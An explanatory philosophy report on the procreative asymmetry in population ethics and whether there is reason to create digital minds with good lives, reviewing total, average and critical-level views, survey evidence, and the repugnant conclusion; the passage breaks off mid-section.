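# The procreative asymmetry and whether there is reason to create flourishing digital minds

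## The question and the ideas needed to state it

The procreative asymmetry is the claim that the misery a new life would contain is a reason not to create it, but the happiness it would contain is no reason to create it. The claim belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many. Philosophers have argued about it since Jan Narveson raised it in 1967, nearly always with human children in mind. It applies equally to minds that run on computers, where the choice can involve far fewer complications.

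Suppose a laboratory has hardware that nobody needs for anything else. It can run a mind whose life would go very well, run a different mind whose life would go very badly, or leave the hardware off. The good life has a value of +100 and the bad one −100, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad. Running either mind would cost nothing, and the choice doesn't affect anyone who already exists. Almost everyone thinks the laboratory has a strong reason not to run the mind with the bad life. Does it have any reason to run the mind with the good life?

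Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a similar case with human beings. One button makes a person called Eve pop into existence for 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Another does the same for Zeke, whose 60 years contain suffering and no happiness. Pressing either button requires no sacrifice from anyone. Pummer thinks it is clearly wrong to create Zeke, but sees nothing wrong with never creating Eve.

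Such artificial cases are useful because real procreation involves many other considerations. Some philosophers think that a child's future happiness is a weak reason to have the child, and that the risks of pregnancy or the harms of overpopulation usually override it. Earl (2017) describes and rejects this position in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*. The laboratory case has no such risks or harms, so even a weak reason to run the happy mind would be decisive. Anyone who still sees no reason to run it therefore can't explain that by saying the reason is overridden.

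### What a digital mind is

In this report, a digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has a life that can go well or badly for it. It might be a future AI system or an emulation of a human brain.

Other writers define the term differently. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as a conscious individual whose psychological states come from an inorganic computing substrate, where "conscious" means that there is something it is like to be that individual. A mind could perhaps meet this definition and have no welfare. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", beings whose conscious experience never feels good or bad. On the view McClelland adopts, it is hard to see how anyone could help or harm a Vulcan, so a laboratory that could run only Vulcans would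 have no +100 or −100 to consider. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* uses the term for any AI system with enough evidence of mattering morally to deserve some consideration as a precaution. That definition is sensible for deciding how to treat a machine that already exists, but it is less helpful for the laboratory's choice, where we stipulate that the lives really would be good or bad.

The question assumes that digital minds are possible and that some of them could have good lives, and people dispute both assumptions. Mogensen and colleagues note that some theories of consciousness rule such minds out and others allow them, while *Why digital minds could be a big deal* puts the chance that an AI system could matter morally for its own sake at about 70%. Opinions on the systems of 2026 range from flat denial to professed uncertainty. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, writes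 in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Suleyman is criticising the AI company Anthropic, whose published constitution for its Claude models says that the company is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being that matters morally for its own sake. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given their architecture, but do not dismiss artificial consciousness outright. In a survey of AI practitioners and the public, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that about half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness, though only 42% of the practitioners strongly rejected the claim that AI will ever need protections like human rights. Better tests may not settle the dispute, because someone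 still has to interpret whether what a test measures amounts to consciousness, as Naaman and Pasquale (2026) point out in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*. The laboratory's choice does not depend on settling these disputes, because it concerns what would follow if flourishing digital minds were possible. Caviola and Saad (2025) collected expert forecasts about such a future in *Futures with Digital Minds*.

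### Welfare and a life worth living

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. There are three main theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life go better, and that their value does not depend wholly on how the one living it feels about them.

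*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) argues that digital minds could do very well by any of these standards. Boredom and tolerance weaken human pleasures. Natural selection may also have favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects them as much. Engineers could design digital minds without such limits. On a list theory, a digital mind could do well by pursuing ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. On a desire theory, a good life might be extremely easy to provide, since a mind could be designed to want something that is already true, such as that at least fourteen stars exist.

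The fourteen-stars mind shows how easily the +100 can mislead. Someone who sees no reason to run that mind may doubt that having one effortless wish come true makes a life good. That is an objection to a theory of welfare, and some desire theorists would agree with it, since they exclude preferences they consider unreasonable. It doesn't settle whether good lives are worth creating. The +100 therefore has to stand for a life that is good on whichever theory of welfare is correct. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, similarly uses "happy" and "miserable" for lives worth living and lives not worth living, without saying what makes them so.

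Earl adopts the philosopher Jeff McMahan's account of when a life is worth living. A life is worth living if the things in it that are good in themselves for the one who lives it outweigh the things that are bad in themselves for them, and not worth living if the bad outweigh the good. A life worth living can therefore include bad stretches. Amy, another of Pummer's imaginary people, has 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, and her life is worth living overall. The account implies only that such a life is good for the one who has it. It is a further and much more contentious claim that the life is also *better* for them than never existing would have been.

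There is also some dispute about whether a mind needs conscious experience to have welfare. Andreas Mogensen set out the case that it doesn't in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If a life goes better when desires are satisfied, then whatever has desires can do better or worse. If desiring something is just being motivated to do what you believe will bring it about, a system with no inner experience could have desires, and so could a corporation. Mogensen prefers a stricter account, on which the desires that matter involve some positive emotion towards the thing desired, but he thinks it is an open question whether emotions require consciousness. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also allows for digital minds with strong desires but little or no conscious experience. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* replies that philosophers developed these theories of welfare while thinking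 almost entirely about beings that can feel. They may have overlooked experience as a background condition because every example they considered met it. In the idle hardware example, we can avoid the problem by supposing that the mind at +100 is conscious and enjoys its life.

### Reasons, obligations and better outcomes

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, there is a pro tanto reason not to shove someone to the ground. If shoving them is the only way to save a stranger's life, the reason to save the stranger outweighs this one, but the harm to the person shoved still counts against the act. Whether an act is obligatory depends on all the considerations together. An act is obligatory if it would be wrong not to do it.

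Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons from permitting ones. A requiring reason counts towards making an act obligatory, and if nothing opposes it, failing to act is wrong. A permitting reason helps make an act acceptable without counting towards making it obligatory. If a boulder is rolling towards a stranger and a bystander can stop it by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything, the bystander must press the button. If the bystander can stop it only by putting their own legs in its path and losing them, there is still a requiring reason to save the stranger, but the loss of their legs permits the bystander to refuse.

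In the laboratory case, running the happy mind involves no sacrifice like losing one's legs. So if the mind's +100 supplies even a weak requiring reason, leaving the machine off seems wrong, not merely a pity. I suspect that many people who would call running the happy mind nice would be reluctant to accept that.

Defenders of the asymmetry can accept that there is some reason to create a happy mind, because a reason can favor an act without making it a duty. Earl takes the asymmetry to deny only that happiness gives a requiring reason to create, so creating the happy mind could still be praiseworthy.

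A claim about which outcome is better also differs from a claim about what someone ought to do. One can say that the world would be better with the happy mind in it without saying that the laboratory ought to run that mind. Consequentialists, who hold that what we ought to do depends on how good the results would be, readily infer the second claim from the first. Pummer rejects this inference, arguing that even if beaming happy people onto a distant uninhabited planet made the world better, nobody would be under any moral pressure to do it.

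That sounds shocking when one thinks of a drowning child, since a passer-by surely must save the child, and the rescue surely makes the world better. Pummer agrees about the duty but grounds it in the objection that could be made, from the child's own point of view, to letting the child die. If the laboratory leaves its machine off, no happy mind exists to have a point of view. Frick also starts with reasons, but derives claims about better and worse outcomes from them. Because of these disagreements, anyone who argues that the happy mind would improve the world must also defend the step from that claim to the conclusion that the laboratory has a reason to run it.

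### The two broad answers

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. If *W* is the total welfare of everyone the choice doesn't affect, the laboratory can bring about a total of *W* + 100 by running the happy mind, *W* by leaving the machine idle, or *W* − 100 by running the miserable mind. Compared with leaving the machine idle, running the happy mind would make the outcome better by as much as running the miserable one would make it worse. If we also have reason to bring about better outcomes, in proportion to how much better they are, then the reason to run the happy mind is as strong as the reason not to run the miserable one, and the asymmetry is false.

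On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that someone can be a digital mind. Leaving the machine off deprives nobody, because the mind that would have been at +100 never exists. Narveson's slogan, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, is that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Running the mind at −100, however, creates someone with good grounds for complaint.

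It is hard to get both of those results from one principle. Earl presents the difficulty as a dilemma about merely possible people, and both minds are merely possible before the laboratory decides. If the welfare of merely possible people gives us no reasons, the +100 is no reason to run the happy mind, but the −100 is also no reason to refrain from running the miserable one. If their welfare does give us reasons, the −100 counts against running the miserable mind, but it seems that the +100 must then count in favour of running the happy one. Earl reports that most of the philosophers who respond by giving up part of the asymmetry give up the claim that happiness is no reason to create. Defenders of the asymmetry have to find a relevant difference between the two minds that does not simply restate it.

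The practical stakes are small for one mind on one idle machine. They are larger because software is easy to copy and because it may become possible to create what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries, beings far more efficient than humans at turning resources into welfare. On many views that value creating good lives, failing to fill the future with such beings would be an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of the future's potential value. If we have duties only to people who already exist, we have no duty to create any of these beings, and we have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people.

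## The asymmetry: its forms and whether people hold it

Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in a 1967 article, "Utilitarianism and New Generations". In 1973 he added that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people", which doesn't address creating miserable people. Jeff McMahan stated both halves together in 1981 and named them "the Asymmetry". He wrote that if a life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create it, but if a life would be worth living, that gives "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create it.

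The bracketed words make a large difference, and several later philosophers, including Frick and Earl, dropped them. McMahan thought that common sense supports the asymmetry but eventually rejected it, as Spears recounts in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019). In 2009 McMahan still found it intuitively compelling but extraordinarily difficult to justify.

### Strong and weak, normative and evaluative

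Frick distinguishes a *normative* asymmetry, about reasons, from an *evaluative* asymmetry, about outcomes. The normative asymmetry is the familiar claim that a life's misery is a strong reason not to create it, but its happiness is no reason to create it. The evaluative asymmetry is the claim that, other things equal, creating a life not worth living makes the world worse, but creating a life worth living does not make it better.

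Both claims also have weak forms. On the weak normative asymmetry, there is some reason to create a happy person, but it is much weaker than the reason not to create a miserable one, and much weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already exists. The weak evaluative asymmetry is a similar claim about the value of outcomes. Frick also mentions a version that covers only happy lives within a neutral range, so there would still be reason to create lives above that range.

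Here is what each version implies for the laboratory with idle hardware:

| Version | The mind at −100 | The mind at +100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong normative | Strong reason not to run it | Its happiness is no reason to run it |
| Weak normative | Strong reason not to run it | Its happiness is a weaker reason to run it |
| Strong evaluative | Running it makes the world worse | Running it does not make the world better |
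| Weak evaluative | Running it makes the world worse | Running it makes the world better, but by less |
| Total view, for comparison | Running it makes the world worse by 100 | Running it makes the world better by 100 |

In this case the weak normative version favors the same choice as the total view, since even a weak reason to run the happy mind is enough when nothing opposes it. The two views would disagree if a single switch ran both minds. On the total view, the +100 and the −100 cancel out, so it doesn't matter whether anyone flips the switch. On the weak version, if happiness counts half as much as misery (an illustrative figure), the sum is 50 − 100 = −50, and the laboratory should not flip it.

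Other philosophers state the asymmetry in terms of permissibility. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, define it as the claim that, other things being equal, it is impermissible to create a miserable person but permissible not to create a happy one. Like Earl's version, this allows that a person's future happiness could be some reason to create them. Because this definition concerns permissibility, any survey below about reasons or outcomes doesn't directly test it.

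### Whether people hold it

Much of the debate relies on the asymmetry's popularity. As Aaron points out in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022), several defenses assume the asymmetry because it seems intuitive, then look for a theory that can accommodate it. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, still writes that most people accept it, or at least most secular people in the West.

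Frick offers some indirect evidence that people hold the asymmetry, borrowed from the philosopher John Broome. Safer roads save lives, and many of the people saved go on to have descendants. Their descendants' total welfare will generally be far greater than their own, yet we routinely ignore it when we judge the value of road safety. This fits the asymmetry, but it is weak evidence, since people may think that enlarging the population isn't a transport department's job.

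Spears tested the claim more directly, with American participants recruited online. They read about a couple with two children who could not decide whether to have a third, then judged whether certain facts would count morally in favor of having the child, count against it, or be irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially bad one, not worth living. Spears ran the study twice, using a nine-point scale the second time. Aaron reports that about 74% of the 232 participants in the first study counted the happiness in favor of having the child and the misery against, while only 12.5% gave the pair of answers that matches the strong asymmetry. Among the 186 participants in the second study, the figures were about 75% and 15.1%.

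A later study by Spears had less one-sided results. Each of 239 participants considered just one quality of life for the child, from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). The better the life, the more often people counted it in favor of having the child. But Aaron observes that even for a life at 10, at most about 47% did. Support for creating happy people seems much lower when people don't see a miserable child alongside the happy one. But the wording also changed between the studies, which could explain some of the difference.

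Spears thinks that the asymmetry is a quick reaction which some people abandon on reflection. In the study with the 0-to-10 scale, half of the participants first took a test of three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, which tends to make people think more carefully. Reading from Spears's graphs, Aaron estimates that 56% of this group counted a life at 10 in favor of having the child, against 38% of those who took the test afterwards. Following the psychologist Joshua Greene, Spears suggests trusting deliberate reasoning over gut reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, as the creation of digital minds is. Still, such a short test prompts only modest reflection, and philosophers who have thought about the asymmetry for decades continue to disagree about it.

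Aaron doubts that the surveys measured whether people think a child's happiness is itself a reason to create it. A happy child might delight its parents and siblings. The couple were already undecided, perhaps because they feared that the child would be ill, and the news that it would be happy removes that fear without being in itself a reason to have the child. The child's joys might also make up for its pains, which would answer an objection to creating it without giving anyone a reason to do so. With only three options, participants who had any of this in mind would probably have chosen "in favor". Spears ran another version stipulating that everyone except the baby would be equally well off either way, and it made no difference to the answers. That addresses the effects on the family, at least if participants took the stipulation seriously, but not the worries about the child itself.

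Spears (2022) answers in *Reply to Aaron* that an intuition is supposed to come before theory, so if isolating the asymmetry takes this much philosophical care, the asymmetry is just another scholarly proposition. This is a good reply to anyone who claims the asymmetry is common sense. It gives weaker support to the claim that the opposite view is common sense, because the same confusions could have inflated the 74%.

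Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about the value of outcomes instead. They ran nine experiments with 5,776 people, and two of these closely resemble the idle-hardware case. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then considered adding one person at +100 or one at −100. They rated the new world from 1 (much worse than before) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. Adding the happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding the unhappy person 3.08. These averages are 1.06 above and 0.92 below the midpoint, and the difference between those distances was not statistically significant.

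The other experiment had 369 participants, some of whom considered an empty world and some a world of 10 billion neutral people. In the empty world, adding a happy person scored 5.64 and adding an unhappy one scored 2.38. In the populated world, the scores were 4.74 and 3.14. Adding a person affected people's judgments more when the world was empty, but the judgments were roughly symmetrical in both worlds.

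William MacAskill cites this research in *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book about the moral importance of the long-term future. In MacAskill's summary, people were just as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. This is accurate for these two experiments, but critics object that the rest of the paper supports the opposite conclusion.

Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people what share of a world's population would have to be happy for that world to be better than no world. The average answer was about 75%. The happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured, so participants may just have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the good and bad experiences were described as mild and equally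 intense. The average answer was still about 62%, although the most common answer was 51%.

The asymmetry also grew with the size of the population. Participants preferred a civilization of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilization in every comparison, and more strongly as the populations grew. In a pilot study by the same team, 172 people imagined a button that would create a world containing 10 people who generally suffer. They were asked how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would push the button, and the median answer was 1,000.

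These results undermine MacAskill's summary as an account of what people in general think, but they fit the weak asymmetry much better than the strong one. If happiness counted for nothing, as the strong asymmetry implies, no number of happy people could make up for the 10 who suffer, yet the typical participant in the pilot named a number.

Another reason for caution about the symmetrical result is that people seem to care a great deal about averages. Caviola and colleagues had 482 people compare a civilization of 1,000 people at +100 with one that had the same people plus another 1,000 at +10. On average, participants preferred the smaller one. They even tended to think that a civilization of 1,000 people at −100 would be better with another 1,000 people at −90, which raises the average by adding people in terrible misery. In the two experiments that MacAskill relies on, everyone else was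 at zero, so adding a person at +100 raised the average as well as the total. Participants might have been less enthusiastic if everyone else had already been at +100. But when Caviola and colleagues asked directly about happy newcomers who would be less happy than average, participants tended to say their coming into existence was good.

We also can't infer from these judgments what people think the laboratory should do. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that someone might consider it good to create a happy person without considering it a duty. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, raises a doubt like Aaron's, that participants may have been thinking of the new person's effects on everyone else.

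Reinstein, in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, summarizes two expert evaluations of the paper commissioned by The Unjournal. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, has only weak confidence in the symmetrical result and expects people's views to depend on which other populations they could choose. Bruers also suspects that the 75% figure comes from asking how many people must be happy for a world to be "overall positive". If people also said that 75% must be *unhappy* for it to be "overall negative", their answers would be symmetrical. The other evaluator, who is anonymous, objects to averaging very different moral views and reporting the result as what "people believe". That seems fair, given how many participants in the equal-intensity experiment gave answers close to 50%.

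Reinstein looked for follow-ups to this research and found none. The nearest evidence on digital minds comes from *Futures with Digital Minds*, the 2025 survey of experts. Respondents rated a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaving aside enforceability, on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The mean rating was 5.1 and the most common was 6. These ratings are weak evidence about the asymmetry, because an expert could want to wait until we know how to avoid creating miserable minds and still think that happy ones are well worth creating.

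### Chappell's argument from the burden on parents

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) argues that people who find the asymmetry intuitive are reacting to something else. Chappell begins with the claim that it is good for "awesome" lives to come into existence, meaning lives that go very well by whatever standard the reader prefers. Chappell thinks many people resist this claim because they fear it would give them a duty to have children.

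The inference is a bad one. Most of us think that giving everything we can to the global poor is too much to ask, even though their welfare matters. Having a child is also a lot to ask. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, and afterwards the parents must either raise the child or give it up for adoption. Even people who would love to be parents could reasonably object to a *duty* to become parents, since this is a personal decision about their own bodies and lives. By contrast, a duty not to have a miserable child is normally no great burden, because no decent person wants to have one.

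On this account our duties are asymmetric, but only because human reproduction happens to be so demanding. Chappell imagines a case without that burden, in which a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant, inaccessible realm unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. Chappell thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

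Chappell responds similarly to the idea that existing people come first. Suppose we can either greatly improve the life of Ann, whose welfare is close to zero, or create a new person, Ben, whose welfare would equal Ann's gain. It seems clear that we should help Ann. The philosopher Melinda Roberts explains this with a view on which it doesn't matter that Ben misses out on a happy life by never existing. Chappell thinks Ann may come first simply because she is badly off. To test this, Chappell replaces Ann with Annabelle, who is already doing very well, and finds it less clear that Annabelle should come before Ben. Anyone who still favors Annabelle could say that we owe some extra concern to people who will exist whatever we decide. Neither of these last two explanations requires Ben's happiness to count for nothing, and both are compatible with the weak asymmetry, which Chappell is happy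 to grant.

In the idle-hardware case, nobody bears the burden of pregnancy or raising a child, and nobody like Ann needs the hardware. If Chappell is right, it should then be wrong for a laboratory to leave the machine off for no reason. But pressing Pummer's button to create Eve also burdens nobody, and Pummer sees nothing wrong with never pressing it, so the burden on parents can't explain that intuition. Chappell allows that some people have the intuition, and denies only that it is widespread enough to belong to common sense. No survey has yet settled how widespread it is.

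The apple case also differs from the laboratory case in a way that may matter. The colony will exist unless someone interferes, while the happy mind will exist only if someone starts it. Chappell chose this setup deliberately, because the duty not to create miserable people is a duty to refrain, and the fair comparison is with a duty to refrain from preventing happy people. To make the laboratory case match, suppose a timer will start the happy mind at midnight unless a technician cancels it, and cancelling would be no burden. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to cancel the timer, but fine not to start the mind by hand, is relying on a difference between preventing something and failing to bring it about, not on a difference between happiness and misery. Someone who thinks it would be fine to cancel the timer does hold the strong asymmetry, and Chappell can't explain that view away by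 pointing to a burden, because the case involves none.

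## Why total views find a reason to create happy minds

On the total view, a technician who cancels the timer makes the world worse by 100. But a philosopher who rejects the total view may still think that the happy mind would improve the world. The other main formulas for ranking populations differ from the total view more on how happy a new mind must be to improve the world than on whether new happiness counts.

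### Three formulas

Let *w* be an individual's welfare over a whole life, and let *n* be the number of individuals who ever live, digital minds included. On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare, Σ*w*. On the average view, it is welfare per individual, Σ*w*/*n*. On a critical-level view, we subtract a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, from each individual's welfare before adding up, which gives Σ(*w* − *c*). A new life then improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. The total view is the special case in which *c* is zero.

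Suppose ten people exist, each at +50, and a laboratory could add one mind without affecting any of them. With a critical level of 20, the formulas give these values:

| View | Formula | Ten people at +50 | Add a mind at +100 | Add a mind at +10 | Add a mind at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Σ*w* | 500 | 600 | 510 | 400 |
| Average | Σ*w*/*n* | 50 | 54.5 | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| Critical level | Σ(*w* − 20) | 300 | 380 | 290 | 180 |

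On all three views, adding the mind at +100 makes the world better and adding the one at −100 makes it worse. The views differ on the mind at +10, which enjoys its life and harms nobody. On the total view, adding it makes the world better by 10. But adding it lowers the average, because everyone else is at +50, and lowers the critical-level sum, because its welfare is 10 below the critical level.

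The average view has few supporters. On this view, adding the mind at +100 would have made the world worse if the ten people had been at +150. In *In Defence of Repugnance*, Huemer (2008) repeats the philosopher Derek Parfit's complaint that such a view makes the case for having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The case for creating a digital mind would depend on this too. The average view can also recommend creating misery. If the only being in existence were in agony, at −100, creating a million more at −99 would raise the average and so count as an improvement. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, makes this point with a similar case. The average view therefore doesn't reliably support even the half of the asymmetry that nearly everyone accepts, that there is reason not to create miserable lives.

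The critical-level view has an asymmetry of its own. With *c* at 20, the mind at +100 adds 80 and the mind at −100 subtracts 120, so running both would make the world worse by 40. For these two minds, that matches the weak evaluative asymmetry. But the view also counts the mind at +10 as a loss even though its life is worth living, which no version of the asymmetry does.

These are all claims about which outcomes are better. Pummer denies that a better outcome always gives us a requiring reason, so he could accept any of them and still think we may leave the hardware off. Greaves says in *Population axiology* that if adding a happy person improves the world, we presumably have at least some moral reason to do it. Greaves adds that other reasons might easily override this one, but there are none in the case of idle hardware.

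### The case for counting new happiness

The simplest argument, from Huemer, is that if it would be bad to create someone whose life would be painful overall, then by analogy it would be good to create someone whose life would be pleasurable overall. This won't persuade people who hold the asymmetry, since they think pleasure and pain differ in this respect.

A case that mixes happy and unhappy lives is harder for defenders of the asymmetry. Huemer imagines creating a million people with a welfare of +10 and one person with a welfare of −10. If the happiness of the million counts for nothing, only the −10 matters, so creating this population is bad. But more than one person in a million is unhappy in every human generation, so by the same reasoning it would be bad for humanity to continue, which hardly anyone believes.

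Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that happiness makes up for misery but doesn't count in favor of creating anyone. Creating Huemer's million and one people would then be acceptable, but no better than creating nobody. Shulman and Bostrom mention a view of this kind, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happiness but must make sure that its total welfare does not fall below zero. So the mixed case defeats only the version of the asymmetry that gives happiness no weight, even as compensation. *Population Ethics* objects that a universe full of flourishing lives, with a few bad ones among them, seems better than a barren rock, not merely no worse.

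Huemer also argues that the value of a good life doesn't depend on when it occurs. Most people think it would be better for humanity to last longer, if the lives are worth living, and they don't think each further generation matters less than the one before. If anthropologists discovered that our species was much older than we had supposed, we would have just as much reason to prevent a nuclear war. If a good life adds the same value whenever it happens, it should also add that value when it happens at the same time as others, in a different place. A larger population is then better for the same reason as a longer-lasting one.

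With software, time and space are easy to exchange. A laboratory could run a thousand happy minds one after another on one machine, or all at once on a thousand machines, and it would be strange if one plan produced much more value than the other. But someone who sees no reason to run even the first mind can agree with this and still think neither plan is worth starting. They may want humanity to survive because extinction would kill people or leave our projects unfinished, not because later generations would be happy. The argument is most persuasive to people who already regret the happiness that extinction would prevent.

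Our judgments about a person also tend to change once that person exists. In another of Huemer's cases, Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third. The child would have a good life, but the parents would be slightly worse off. A friend tells them it would be better not to have the child. They have a daughter, Sally, anyway, and everything turns out as expected. Twenty years later, at a family dinner, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second outrageous, although the friend is making the same comparison both times. Huemer trusts our reaction to the second remark, because it is hard to sympathize with someone who doesn't exist yet.

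Our judgment about Sally may be the wrong one to trust. We might be too generous to her because she is present to draw our sympathy, while people who were never created are not. Huemer has found a real inconsistency, but we could remove it by revising either judgment.

Even if new happiness counts, each additional happy life might add less value as happy lives become more common, or as copies of the same mind multiply. Many goods have diminishing value in this way. For example, a hundred dollars matters less to a millionaire than to a poor person. Huemer replies that money has diminishing value because each extra dollar adds less to its owner's welfare. Welfare isn't a means to more welfare, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, and Huemer can't find another that does.

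### Super-beneficiaries

If the value of happy lives doesn't tail off, it matters a great deal how many digital minds we could create and how happy they could be. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes by which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, getting far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Some of the routes work on nearly any theory of welfare, and others need a particular one:

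| Theory of welfare | Route | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly any | Copying | Once the hardware exists, software is quick to duplicate |
| Nearly any | Cost of living | Digital minds don't need food, housing or medicine |
| Nearly any | Speed | Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year |
| Nearly any | Mind size | Minds much smaller or larger than ours might turn computing power into welfare more efficiently |
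| Hedonism | Hedonic skew | More of the mind's life could be pleasant and less of it painful |
| Hedonism | Hedonic range | Its pleasures could exceed anything a human brain can feel |
| Desire theories | Cheap preferences | It could want things that are easy to provide |
| Desire theories | Strong preferences | It could want things more intensely than humans do |
| Objective list theories | Objective goods | It could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and a perfect moral record |

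The arguments from copying and low energy use need the fewest assumptions. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That would give 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, without assuming that digital minds are happier than we are.

Speed doesn't simply multiply this figure, because a faster mind needs more hardware. If running a mind ten times as fast costs about ten times as much, the same money would pay for ten minds at normal speed, and the two options would be about equally good on the total view. But speeding up one mind gives all the extra life to one individual, who may already exist, so even someone who cares only about existing beings could value the speedup.

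If a mind's welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build it, we would get the most welfare from vast numbers of tiny minds, but if it grows faster, we would get the most from a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

Strong preferences are the most doubtful route. In standard utility theory, the strength of a preference is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Doubling all the numbers that represent what a mind wants doesn't change its choices, so we can't use those numbers to show that it wants anything twice as much as we do. Comparing strength between agents requires a further standard, such as the emotion that accompanies a desire. Giving every agent equal weight instead would mostly rule out this route, but a system as simple as a thermostat might then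 count as much as a person.

Shulman and Bostrom think it fairly likely that at least one of the nine routes would work, because the routes don't all rely on the same theory of welfare. For example, someone who doubts that software could feel superhuman bliss may still accept that it would be cheap to run. But all nine routes would fail if digital minds can't have welfare.

Arithmetic explains why Shulman and Bostrom say that many views would count forgoing these minds as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, taking their energy example at face value, that the same resources could support either 10 billion humans or 1.2 trillion digital minds, each at +50. The totals are 500 billion and 60 trillion. On the total view, a future with only the humans would have less than 1% of the value it could have had, which is nearly as great a loss as having no future at all, even if every human is content.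 The same reasoning would favor replacing humans altogether, unless some compromise reserved a share of the resources for them.

The critical-level view gives the same ratio here, since every life is 30 above the critical level, but on the average view the two futures are equally good, because everyone is at +50 in both. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a view additive if the value of a world is the sum of what each valuable thing in it contributes. Additive views support arguments from enormous scale, and other views need not. But the paper also shows that if a large enough population exists whatever we do, many non-additive views agree with some additive one. For example, if a quadrillion beings already average +50, adding a mind at welfare *w* changes the average by about (*w* − 50) divided by a quadrillion, and adding a second changes it by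 about the same amount, so the average view behaves like a critical-level view with *c* at 50.

### The repugnant conclusion

Adding up welfare also leads to the best-known objection to the total view. Ten billion lives at +100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and so do ten trillion lives at +0.1. If we add one more life at +0.1 to the second population, the total view ranks it above the first. In 1984, Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the general claim that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

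Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes two ways a life could be barely worth living. It might contain great joys that only just outweigh its agonies, or its pleasures might all be feeble, as in a life of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* argues that the repugnant conclusion is a problem for anyone who thinks welfare matters at least when everything else is equal, not only for utilitarians.

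For human beings, the comparison has little practical relevance. As *Population Ethics* stresses, the total view doesn't recommend a larger population if crowding would lower total welfare. Software might make the comparison more relevant. If welfare grows more slowly than the cost of building a mind, the best use of resources on the total view could be a huge number of minds with very little welfare each. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that unrestricted copying could drive wages down to the bare cost of running a mind. A mind on such low wages could still be happy, however, if it were designed to enjoy itself.

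The total view has an even less welcome implication, the very repugnant conclusion. Compare the ten billion lives at +100 with a world that contains ten billion lives at −100 and slightly more than twenty trillion at +0.1. The miserable lives subtract one trillion and the barely good ones add slightly more than two trillion, so the second world has the higher total. The total view therefore ranks a world with ten billion people in torment and trillions whose lives are barely worth living above a world where ten billion people flourish. *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, a forum post, says that some people come to accept the ordinary version, sometimes reluctantly, but that this one is harder to accept.

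### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

A positive critical level, *c*, blocks both conclusions as stated. If *c* is 20, each life at +0.1 lowers the world's value by 19.9, so adding trillions of them makes the world worse.

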